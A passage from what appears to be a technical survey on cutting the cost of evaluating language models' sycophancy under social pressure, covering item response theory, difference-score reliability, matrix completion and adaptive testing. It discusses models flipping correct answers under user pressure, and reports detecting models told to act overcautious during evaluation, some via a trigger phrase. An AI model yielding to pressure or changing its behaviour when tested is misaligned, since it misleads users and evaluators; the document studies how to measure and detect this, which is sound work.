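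More repeats would not solve this because asking the same model again adds no new respondent, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. In their simulations, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. They also fitted one 2PL equation to a mixture of right-or-wrong answers and the probabilities that some models assign to the correct option. A model with probabilities improved the calibration more than a model without them. This works only if both kinds of data have the same expected value. When Takayama and Shimizu combined two public sets of MMLU results, abilities shifted systematically between the two testing procedures.

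Single answers can also be noisy, even at temperature zero. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again from the same services, the score changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark, but on 25% of items in TruthfulQA, where the automatic grader applies a threshold to a similarity score.

Some items discriminate badly because their answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for these among about 21,000 items that they had put to 114 models. They gave each item's curve a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*:

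*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

They fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that the strongest models' probability of matching the key approaches 1, and once with the ceiling at 0, so that stronger models match the key less often. They treated the key as suspect if the second fit was better. GPT-5.4, summarising the opinions of other strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Wrong keys are particularly harmful in a manipulation test because, if the user pushes a correct option that the key marks wrong, a model that corrects its mistake is counted as having flipped.

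### Adding pressure to the equation

So far the equation has no place for an authority claim or a threat. *Explanatory* item response models add known features of the respondent, the item or the combination of the two. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* sets out the standard version, which De Boeck and Wilson introduced. For a manipulation test with conditions *k*, the equation could be

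log-odds of a correct answer = *a*ᵢ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ᵢ) − *δ*ₖ − *s*ₘₖ − *d*ᵢₖ

The last three terms are zero in the neutral condition. Under pressure:

- *δ*ₖ is the average loss in log-odds over models and items. In a factorial design, it is a sum of main effects and interactions.
- *s*ₘₖ is the amount by which model *m* loses more than the average model, or less if it is negative.
- *d*ᵢₖ is the amount by which item *i* is more vulnerable to this pressure than the average item.

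A model with log-odds of 2 on an item without pressure has an 88% chance of being right. If pressure causes an average loss of 1, the chance falls to 73%. It falls to 62% if the model is also more susceptible than most (*s* = 0.5), and to 38% if the item is unusually vulnerable as well (*d* = 1).

Educational testers call the *d* terms *differential item functioning*. They look for questions that are harder for one group of students than for another group of the same ability, often because of the wording. Here the "groups" are the same language model in different conditions. With 500 items and six pressures, there are 3,000 such terms for the single pressures alone. That is too many to estimate well separately, so analysts usually treat them as draws from a normal distribution, estimate its spread, and pull each item's estimate towards zero. That spread is the log-odds counterpart of τ, the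 variation in the effect between items. The regression in *Talked Out of the Truth* was a simpler model of this kind, without the *s* or *d* terms. PromptEval, which the next section covers, uses related equations for different wordings of a prompt.

An evaluator who leaves out the *d* terms gets a much simpler problem. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) did this for languages instead of pressures. It gave every model a separate ability in each language but every item a single difficulty, and set all discriminations equal. For one item in two conditions, the difference in log-odds is then

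(*θ*ₘ₁ − *b*ᵢ) − (*θ*ₘ₂ − *b*ᵢ) = *θ*ₘ₁ − *θ*ₘ₂

The difficulty cancels, so any set of items would give the same estimate apart from noise. If this held for pressure, an evaluator could measure susceptibility on whichever items took the least compute.

This assumption does not hold across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated items with their English originals and found that difficulty had shifted significantly for 48% of the items tested in MGSM and 32% of those in MMLU. The average absolute shift was 1.14 log-odds units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. Across both tests, this changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for an item whose difficulty was close to the model's ability. Noise in the estimates inflates these averages, and translation changes the question itself, which a threat does not. Even so, the shifts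 are common enough that an evaluator should test the *d* terms before assuming that they are zero.

### One trait or several

A short test of susceptibility would be most useful if susceptibility were a single trait, because items run under one pressure would then help predict the effect of another. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best data on this. It tested 16 models on questions about medical images. After a model answered correctly, the user applied one of seven pressures, including a rebuke from an expert, a consensus among doctors, a senior consultant's opinion, and "mimicry", which draws attention to one particular wrong option.

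The published correlations between pressures, calculated across models, do not match the flip rates that the same paper lists for each model. The published values range from −0.51 (for mimicry and the senior consultant) to 0.80, which would suggest several distinct traits. The listed flip rates instead give 21 positive correlations, from 0.45 to 0.95 with an average of 0.74, and the −0.51 becomes +0.45. Based on these rates, a single component accounts for more than three-quarters of the variance.

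A correlation of 0.45 across 16 models is still weak evidence for one trait, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.77. Much of the agreement comes from differences between kinds of model, since the specialist medical models averaged a 70.5% flip rate and the commercial systems 43.6%. The researchers also kept only items on which a representative model had flipped under pressure, so the rates describe items chosen for being vulnerable. A general trait can also hide large exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which was the most susceptible of the 16 to the senior consultant (76%) and the least susceptible to mimicry (25%).

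*Talked Out of the Truth* contains a similar case. In single-turn tests, Mistral Small 4 had the highest average rate of sycophantic reasoning across five types of pressure, at 61%, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most susceptible to a flat statement of the wrong answer, at 79%. A short test that used only flat statements would have wrongly identified GPT-5.4 Mini as the most sycophantic model overall.

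The 2PL equation may also be unsuitable for susceptibility, because it assumes that more ability always means more success. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on a test where the user is always wrong, but would fail badly when a user corrects a real mistake. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "bi-logistic" equation for such tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) applies it by giving each item a lower and an upper limit, and a model does well if its tendency falls between them. Fitting this equation to deference would require items on which the user is right, which few sycophancy tests include.

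### The reliability of a difference

A more basic objection is that susceptibility is a difference between two scores, and a difference can be much less reliable than either of them. *Reliability* here is the share of the variance between models that reflects real differences between them. For two scores with equal variances, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the reliability of their difference as

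(*r*₁ + *r*₂ − 2*r*₁₂) / (2 − 2*r*₁₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the scores and *r*₁₂ is the correlation between them. Suppose the neutral score and the score under threat each have a reliability of 0.9, and they correlate at 0.8 because models that know more do better in both conditions. The difference then has a reliability of (0.9 + 0.9 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.6) = 0.5.

For example, two scores might each have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is error. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common, so the difference has a variance of only 0.4. The error variances add up to 0.2, which is half the variance of the difference, so its reliability is 0.5. Raising that to 0.8 would take four times as much data, and raising it to 0.9 would take nine times as much.

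Psychologists have met this problem in the Stroop task, where people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Almost any small sample shows the effect, but *Reliability and statistical power* notes that its size often ranks people inconsistently when they take the test twice. *The reliability paradox*, by Hedge and colleagues, attributes this to subtracting one condition's response time from the other's, which works as an experimental control because it removes differences between people.

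The objection applies to ranking models, not to measuring the average effect of a threat. If a threat lowered every model's score by exactly 10 points, the reliability of the difference would be zero because the models would not differ in susceptibility, but the 10-point effect could still be estimated very precisely. *Beyond classical metrics* makes the same point about physiological measurements.

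The figure of 0.5 also depends on the errors in the two scores being independent. When a model is tested on the same items in both conditions, some of its error comes from items that happen to suit it, and that part cancels in the difference. If half of the error were shared, the reliability of the difference would be 0.75.

Items chosen to measure ability can therefore be poor at measuring susceptibility. A test of neutral ability favours items that the model gets right about half the time. If a threat lowers the log-odds by 3, the chance of a correct answer on those items falls from 50% to 5%, where a further change is hard to detect. If discriminations are equal, the difference in ability is easiest to estimate from items whose chances of a correct answer before and after the threat are equally far from 50%, in this case 82% and 18%. The 50% items need almost twice as many calls for the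 same precision, calculated by adding the inverse of the information in the two conditions.

Items that the model answers correctly only some of the time also make flip rates less accurate, because chance errors on them can be counted as flips. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts a changed answer as true sycophancy only if the model was right before the pressure, but one right answer on such an item is weak evidence that the model can reliably answer it.

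tinyBenchmarks weights each question in its short test to represent a cluster of questions on which past models had similar results without pressure. Flattery may not affect all the questions in a cluster equally, so the weighted average could recover the neutral score almost perfectly and still give a biased estimate of flattery's effect. A random sample of items avoids this bias.

The remedy is to calibrate items on the difference between past models' answers with and without pressure, and to keep the items whose change best separates susceptible models from robust ones. This approach has had some success in psychology, where *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned versions of Stroop-like tasks gave reliable individual differences in under 100 trials. The obstacle for language models is that there are too few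 models to serve as respondents. An and colleagues ran their grid on six models and De Marez and colleagues ran single pressures on 56, but even 192 models were barely enough to calibrate ability alone.

### Models outside the calibrated range

Calibration also assumes that new models resemble the old ones. If a new model's ability is far above every item's difficulty, it passes almost every item, and the test shows only that its ability is high. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that errors can be larger when a model fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, or when capabilities jump rapidly, and recommend recalibrating regularly. When Bowyer and colleagues tested models stronger than those used for calibration, a random sample of questions beat all but one of the structured methods.

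This is a practical concern for the safety calibration too. The newest Anthropic models among the 192 were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5.4 nano, so current frontier models may well be outside the calibration's range. Models also change while keeping the same name. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested one service after two months, its scored results differed on 34% of TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% from the service's ordinary variation.

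An evaluator can partly check whether a new model fits the old parameters. *Person-fit* statistics compare a model's pattern of answers with the pattern expected at its estimated ability, and so can flag a model that fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had instructed to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of runs in which the model was overcautious only in its weakest harm category, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was overcautious on every item, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability. The check would also miss a model that pressure affects equally on all items. To detect that effect, the evaluator needs to run some items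 both with and without the pressure. Choosing those items at random also lets the evaluator check whether the short test still predicts the full one.

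## Predicting the cells that were not run

An evaluator can run cells scattered across the grid and use a statistical model to predict the answers in the rest. A planned fraction, by contrast, skips whole conditions, and a short test skips whole items. In the running example, 3,200 calls cover a tenth of the 32,000 cells. If the calls are spread evenly, each condition is tested on 50 of the 500 items, and each item under six or seven of the 64 conditions. The model can then predict an empty cell from the same item's answers under other conditions and from other items' answers under the same condition.

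### One hundred templates from 200 answers

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called PromptEval. It estimates how a model's score varies over many prompt templates, which present the same question with different wording or formatting. It works in four steps:

1. Choose the cells. The algorithm takes a template with the fewest answers so far, then an item with the fewest answers among those not yet run with that template, and repeats this until the budget is gone. Purely random draws would leave some templates with hardly any answers.
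2. Fit a logistic model in which the log-odds of a correct answer are *θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ, with one term for template *i* and one for item *j*. This is an IRT equation with templates in place of language models. The template term can be a free number, or the evaluator can calculate it from features of the template, such as whether it contains colons.
3. Estimate each template's score by adding the correct answers observed to the predicted probabilities for the items not run, then dividing by the number of items.
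4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median, the 5th percentile or any other quantile.

The main test used 15 open models, the 57 subjects of MMLU and 100 templates. For each model and subject, Maia Polo and colleagues ran the complete grid, then gave PromptEval between 200 and 1,600 of the answers. The smallest budget was on average 0.88% of the grid, or two answers per template. Averaging two answers can only give a score of 0%, 50% or 100%, but a model's best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points within a subject. Every version of PromptEval had a smaller error than these averages, where error is the average gap between the sorted estimates and the sorted true scores.

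With 200 answers, the versions of PromptEval that used template features could estimate the median accurately, but extreme quantiles usually needed more answers. This matters for manipulation tests because the worst of 64 conditions is a very extreme quantile. PromptEval's advantage also shrank when Maia Polo and colleagues kept only 20 templates, because it had fewer templates to share information across.

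The templates differed in formatting and wording, not in social pressure. To adapt the method, an evaluator could describe each condition by coding each of the six pressures as on or off. The template term would then be a sum of six main effects. To allow for interactions between pressures, the evaluator would have to add products of the codes.

### When a pressure works on only some items

Even with those products, the equation has no term for an interaction between a condition and an item, so in its predictions a threat lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item.

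Suppose a model answers every item correctly 90% of the time, except under one combination of pressures, where half the items fall to 30% and the other half stay at 90%. The two halves look alike in the other 63 conditions, so their fitted item terms are almost equal, and the fitted model predicts about 60% for every item under the harmful combination. That average is right if the sampled items are split evenly between the two halves. But an evaluator looking for vulnerable items could not tell them from the robust ones, and would wrongly conclude that the robust items were at risk.

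A random sample can miss a rarer weakness entirely. If the combination works on only 20 of the 500 items, a sample of 50 has about a 12% chance of containing none of them. The fitted model would then predict that the combination is harmless. PromptEval proves that its estimates approach the truth as the grid grows, but the proof assumes that the equation is correct, so it doesn't rule out this error.

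### Matrix completion

PromptEval uses only answers from the model under test. If earlier models have run the full grid, their answers may show which items are vulnerable to which pressures. The evaluator can put all the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each cell of the grid, then predict the missing results in the new model's row. This is *matrix completion*, which recommendation systems use to predict a viewer's rating of a film from other viewers' ratings.

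It works if a few underlying dimensions explain most of the table. With two dimensions, the entry for model *i* and column *j* is approximately

*u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂

where the *u*s describe the model and the *v*s describe the column. The first dimension might be knowledge and the second deference to the user. A column for a vulnerable item under a threat would depend heavily on deference, so this model can represent the interaction that PromptEval's equation leaves out. Fifty earlier models and 32,000 cells give 1.6 million entries, but a new model adds only two unknown numbers, *u*ᵢ₁ and *u*ᵢ₂, which a modest number of answers can estimate. Mathematicians call a table with this structure *low-rank*.

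The number of dimensions needed depends on what the table contains. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the entries filled. Two dimensions gave the best predictions of held-out scores and explained over 90% of the variance in the largest complete parts of the table. Each entry is an average over a whole benchmark, so chance variation between single answers has mostly cancelled out. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) examined five tables of results on individual prompts and needed up to 16 dimensions to explain just over half of the variance.

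*Synthetic Combinations* (2023) studies the setting closest to a factorial grid, in which each of many units could receive any of 2ᵖ combinations of *p* treatments. In a manipulation test, the units could be items. The method describes each unit's responses by main effects and interactions. It assumes that only a few of these are nonzero, as planned fractions do, and that they follow a low-rank pattern across units, as matrix completion does. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) extends low-rank methods to tables with more than two dimensions, which would suit a grid of models, items and conditions, although it studies pairwise comparisons of models.

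### Correcting the predictions

Filling the gaps in a row with predictions and then averaging it can give a very precise but wrong estimate. Suppose an evaluator runs a random 50 of the 500 items under a threat and the model gets 12 wrong, or 24%. If a useless predictor gives each of the remaining 450 items a 60% chance of error, the completed row averages 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 60% = 56.4% error. Predictions make up nine-tenths of the row, so their bias dominates the average.

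CollabEval, a method from Google DeepMind, uses matrix completion for the predictions and then corrects them with the observed answers. Let *Y*ⱼ be the outcome in cell *j*, *f*ⱼ its prediction, *N* the number of cells and *n* the number sampled at random. The estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ over all cells + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ) over the sampled cells

The first term is the mean prediction. The second is the mean *residual*, the average of observed minus predicted outcomes in the cells that were run. Over repeated random samples, the mean residual averages *Ȳ* − *f̄*, where *Ȳ* and *f̄* are the mean outcome and mean prediction over all *N* cells. Adding the first term, *f̄*, gives *Ȳ*, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are.

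With the useless predictor, the corrected estimate is 60% + (24% − 60%) = 24%, the same as the plain sample average. Now suppose a better predictor gives an average error rate of 18% over all 500 items and 20% over the 50 sampled ones. The corrected estimate is 18% + (24% − 20%) = 22%. Based on these predictions, the sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the correction subtracts two points from the sample average. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a *control variate*. The prediction-powered correction for biased judges described earlier uses the same formula, but a judge needs a reply to grade, while matrix completion can predict the results of calls that were not run.

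The predictions for the sampled cells must not use the answers in those cells, or the residuals will look too small. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the sampled prompts into ten groups and predict each group without using its own answers. The sampling must also be random. If some cells are more likely to be chosen than others, the evaluator has to weight each residual by the inverse of the probability of choosing its cell. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses this kind of correction for tests in which the predictions change as answers arrive.

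### How much the predictions can save

Poor predictions don't bias the corrected estimate, but they can make it noisier. CollabEval avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a weight, which it estimates from the data and which falls to zero if they are uninformative. With the best weight and a large sample, the variance is

(Var(*Y*)/*n*) × (1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)*r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. This is the variance for a claim about new items of the same kind. At an error rate of 20%, Var(*Y*) is 0.16, so 50 answers alone give a standard error of 5.7 points. If *r* is 0.6 and the other 450 items have predictions, it falls to 4.7 points. The interval is 18% narrower, and the 50 answers are worth about 74.

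Chance variation limits the gain. With the planning value of σ² = 0.1, unpredictable noise within cells accounts for 0.10 of the total variance of 0.16. Even someone who knew every item's exact probability of error would reach an *r*² of only 0.06/0.16 = 0.375, a correlation of 0.61.

The limit is much tighter for a manipulation effect measured with one call in each of two conditions. The variance of an item's observed effect is τ² + 2σ² = 0.24, of which only τ² = 0.04 reflects real differences in vulnerability, so perfect predictions of those differences would narrow the interval by only 8%. Results from earlier models are best at predicting item difficulty, but difficulty cancels when one condition is subtracted from the other. With 32 calls on each sampled item, the noise term falls to 0.0125, and perfect predictions would narrow the interval for a main effect by 44%. Predictions from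 earlier models therefore help most when the evaluator runs many calls on each of a few items, and only if the same items tend to be vulnerable in different models.

Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on stored scores from five benchmarks, covering instruction following, MMLU, question answering with evidence, translation and software repair. They resampled each dataset 10,000 times and hid most of the target models' scores. CollabEval's 90% intervals had coverage close to 90%, but intervals from uncorrected completion did not. When the evaluator ran only a small share of the prompts, CollabEval's intervals for a model's score were on average over 20% narrower than those from a random sample, and over 30% narrower on the question-answering data. CollabEval needed about 45% of the prompts to match a random sample of 60%.

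The advantage was greatest with 10% to 20% of the prompts run and shrank as the share grew. Running two new models on the same prompts gave the narrowest intervals for the difference between them. The same should apply to two conditions of one model.

### Which cells to leave empty

Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, compared several patterns of missing cells. The main table covered 30 "agents" and 200 summarisation items. The agents were language models with various settings and deliberate distortions. Each score measured how well a judge model distinguished the agent's responses from those of the other agents. Robertson fitted a model that added one term for the agent and one for the item, then predicted a held-out fifth of the table.

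With scores for 80% of the table, the typical prediction error was 0.111 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 33%, it was 0.117, and the ranking of the agents was almost unchanged (correlation 0.97). Giving every agent a random share of the items, or every item a random share of the agents, kept the error below 0.12 with about 26% of the table. Choosing each agent-item pair independently did worse at similar coverage, probably because it left some agents and items with few scores. This is consistent with PromptEval's use of balanced sampling.

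These savings may not transfer to single right-or-wrong answers. Each of Robertson's scores averaged comparisons with the other agents, so it was less noisy than one answer. Those comparisons also needed the other agents' responses, so leaving out scores reduced judging more than inference.

The table must also be connected, meaning that no part of it is cut off from the rest. If half the items ran only under one set of conditions and the other half only under another, a difference in scores between the halves could come from either the items or the conditions. Robertson required a connected table with at least three scores for each agent and each item, and found this difficult to maintain below 15% coverage.

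The additive model also fails if particular agents do unusually well or badly on particular items. To check for this, Robertson recommends running a small complete block and calculating, for pairs of agents and pairs of items,

Δ = *s*₁₁ − *s*₂₁ − *s*₁₂ + *s*₂₂

where *s*₁₂ is the score of the first agent on the second item. This is an interaction, and it is zero if the scores are additive. Robertson suggests that a median absolute value below 0.2 is good enough. An evaluator could replace the agents with conditions, but would need repeats. With σ² = 0.1 and one answer per cell, noise alone gives Δ a standard deviation of 0.63.

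A condition with no runs is harder to predict than one with a few. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured a similar difference for whole tasks in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. Their method compares models by their answers to similar questions, so the models need not have answered the same ones. They tested the method alone and combined with existing methods, on two collections of benchmarks. The table shows the average absolute errors for the combined version.

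| Answers from the model on the task | Other data | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | All tasks covered | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| None | All models, half the tasks covered | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| None | Ten models, a fifth of the tasks covered | 0.172 | 0.108 |

The plain average of eight real answers had errors of 0.092 and 0.081, about as good as using predictions from dozens of other models and no real answers.

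*N²-Bench* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) used PromptEval's data to predict whole distributions of scores over the 100 templates. Each combination of model and subject was kept with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. To predict a missing combination, the nearest-neighbour method finds models with similar distributions on other subjects and averages their distributions on the subject in question. A second version uses similar subjects instead. The error fell as more combinations were kept. Each combination had either all 100 templates or none, so the test shows that results for some models and subjects can help predict results for others, but it doesn't show that the method can predict results for a template nobody has run.

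Chin and colleagues also found, mainly on data from other fields, that standard matrix completion can do badly when the gaps are not random. A manipulation test could have such gaps if replies under threats exceed the length limit more often and the evaluator drops them. The remaining replies would then misrepresent the threat condition, and neither completion nor the correction would fix the bias.

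### New models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from replays, in which researchers hide part of a complete table and predict it from the rest. Replays can measure errors exactly, but models hidden at random resemble the visible ones more than a new release might. CollabEval ran a more realistic test on one of its five datasets, AlpacaEval, where it predicted results for the 17 latest submissions from 204 earlier ones.

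Bowyer and colleagues also ran a harder replay, in which they used 30 models from the weaker half on each benchmark to predict the scores of the strongest 30%, using a tenth of the questions. The first column shows the typical error in percentage points when the test models resembled the source models, and the second shows it when the test models were stronger.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
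|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions with regression | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Random questions, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random questions, corrected predictions | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The uncorrected regression was the best method for familiar models and one of the worst for stronger ones. The correction lost some precision on familiar models but avoided most of the extra error on stronger ones. Coming from a new developer did not by itself make a model harder to predict. The regression's error stayed at 1.9 points when Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama.

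The corrected method in that table comes from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that every method depends on similarity between models. Their corrected estimator consistently beat the plain average of a random sample, even for stronger models, but they describe the gains as modest.

None of these tests involved social pressure. Models can respond to it in opposite directions, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did under directive control. Suppose earlier models yielded 35% of the time under one kind of pressure, but a new model yields only 10%. If the evaluator runs 50 of the 500 items and fills in the rest with predictions from the earlier models, the estimate will be about 32.5%. The correction brings it to about 10%, but the interval will be no narrower than one computed from the 50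 answers alone unless the items predicted to be more vulnerable still are. If the evaluator runs no items under that pressure, there are no residuals to correct with, so the estimate stays at 35%.

The evaluator therefore needs to run some randomly chosen items in every condition that the report will describe separately. Fifty items in each of the 64 conditions take 3,200 calls, a fifth of the budget. At an error rate of 20%, the mean residual in one condition would have a standard error of up to about 5.7 points if the predictions are at least mildly informative. This sample would therefore detect the 25-point surprise above but could easily miss one of 5 points. To check the predicted main effect of a pressure, the evaluator can compare the mean residual across the 32 conditions where the pressure is on with the mean across the 32 where it is off. If the residuals are roughly independent,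 the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.4 points.

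## Adaptive allocation while the evaluation runs

Running 50 random items in every condition takes 3,200 of the 16,000 calls, and the results can guide how to allocate the rest. Some conditions may hardly affect the model, while others produce a mix of right and wrong answers, and 50 calls are too few to estimate their accuracy well. An adaptive design uses the results so far to choose the next call or decide when to stop. This can save calls, but it makes the amount of data in each condition depend on the answers, and ordinary averages and confidence intervals assume that it doesn't.

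### Choosing the next item

Computerised adaptive testing needs items whose difficulty and discrimination the evaluator has already estimated from earlier models. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the average for the calibration models.
2. Calculate the Fisher information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), of every unused item at the current estimate, and run the item with the most.
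3. Score the answer and re-estimate ability from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose one item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the model has an even chance of passing it. Its information is 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. Another item has a discrimination of 1 and the model has a 90% chance of passing it, so its information is only 0.09. The algorithm runs the first. If the model passes and the prior on ability is standard normal, the ability estimate rises from 0 to about 0.49, and the next item will be harder. Ten items as informative as the first give a standard error of 1/√5.6 = 0.42. It would take 63 items like the second to match that.

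### What adaptive tests saved

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this algorithm to follow models during training. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested 61 to 94 saved versions (checkpoints) from each of six training runs. They compared adaptive testing with two methods that choose items at random, one scored by accuracy and the other by estimated ability. In the table, rank error is the gap between a model's rank predicted from one benchmark and its actual rank on another that tests the same capability. Jumpiness is how much the score fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. Lower values are better for both.

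| Items and score | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Jumpiness, 10 items | Jumpiness, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, the improvement in rank error came mostly from scoring by ability, and the improvement in jumpiness mostly from choosing items adaptively. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, averaging 0.01 per 100 MMLU questions compared with 0.75 for random selection. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test at a fixed precision instead of a fixed length, it took about 20 items early in one training run and more than 80 midway through.

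A larger system, ATLAS, uses such a stopping rule throughout. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated it on most of a pool of more than 3,000 models and tested it on the rest (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*). ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid reusing the same few, and stops after 30 to 500 items. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test with a bank of 5,600 items, it needed an average of 41 items to reach a standard error of 0.1.

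That standard error was too low. It implies an average error of about 0.08 in ability, but on HellaSwag the estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average. The formula leaves out error in the item parameters, and a rule that selects for high discrimination will favour items whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration. When ability was converted to accuracy, ATLAS with 41 to 70 items was about as close to the full score as 100 random items on the three benchmarks in the main results. It therefore needed 30% to 60% fewer items than random sampling, whereas the headline reduction of up to 90% is relative to the full benchmarks. On a science test, the error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 when Li and colleagues calibrated on older models and tested newer ones.

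The closest evidence for safety evaluation comes from *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, which applied the Fluid Benchmarking algorithm to six safety benchmarks. It measured how well a short test reproduced each full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the rank correlation at the length where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row uses the longest length tried. The fixed set is the same for every new model and contains the items that most reduce the standard errors for the calibration models.

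| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

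The savings over the full benchmark range from 80% to 99.9%, but random items did better on HarmBench and on SafetyBench, where they reached 0.90 with about 556 items. The fixed set was never more than 0.05 behind the adaptive test, so most of the gain came from knowing which items are informative and little from tailoring them to each model. Ranking ten models is also easier than measuring how far a threat shifts one of them.

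All three studies applied their rules to answers already collected for the whole benchmark. None used a live model's answer to choose the next call, so they did not test practical drawbacks such as having to wait for each answer before sending the next prompt.

### Sending calls where answers vary

An evaluator without calibrated items can still decide how many repeats each cell gets. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that a survey estimates an average most precisely when each group's sample is proportional to its size times its standard deviation. When cells are weighted equally, the most precise allocation gives each cell calls in proportion to its standard deviation.

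Suppose a model flips to the wrong answer on 50% of calls in one cell and 2% in another. The standard deviations are √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50 and √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so the first cell should get 0.50/0.64 = 78% of the calls and the second 22%. With 100 calls, the standard error of the average flip rate is 3.2 points under this split and 3.7 under an equal split, which would need 132 calls to reach 3.2. The average must still weight the two cells equally, which gives 26%. Pooling all the calls would overstate it at about 39%.

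The gain is much smaller for a main effect over many items, because extra repeats reduce only the noise within cells. In the design with 500 items and 32 calls per item, that noise makes up 24% of the variance. Cutting that part of the variance by a quarter would lower the standard error from 1.02 points to 0.99.

The evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviations first, usually from a pilot. In the 2% cell, ten pilot calls have an 82% chance of showing no flips, in which case the estimated standard deviation is zero. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) analyses a two-stage rule that assigns the entire second stage to the other group when one group's estimate is too small. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the resulting loss of precision to trusting a small estimate, and notes that with yes-or-no outcomes a pilot of any size can show no variation in exactly one group.

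This can happen even when an equal split would be ideal. If two conditions both have a 10% flip rate and each gets ten pilot calls, there is a 45% chance that exactly one shows no flips. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that the method can do worse than an equal split when the groups have similar variances or the outcomes are heavy-tailed. Rare flips are heavy-tailed in this sense, because their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from extreme values, is 48 at a flip rate of 2%, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. For normally distributed outcomes, *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) derives a condition under which the two-stage method is at least as good as an equal split, and reports that the method did better in experiments with moderate samples.

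A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary flip and one imaginary non-flip to each cell's pilot results. A cell with no flips in ten calls then has an estimated flip rate of 1/12 and a standard deviation of 0.28. If it split the remaining calls with a cell that had five flips in ten, it would get 36% of them instead of none.

### Searching for rare failures

Neyman allocation works well for estimating an average failure rate because conditions that almost never fail add little to the estimate's error. But a safety evaluator may care most about those conditions. Suppose the model fails 1% of the time in one of the 64 conditions. Splitting 16,000 calls equally gives that condition 250 calls, which have a 92% chance of showing at least one failure. If the evaluator instead runs 50 calls per condition and drops the conditions with no failures, the chance falls to 39%.

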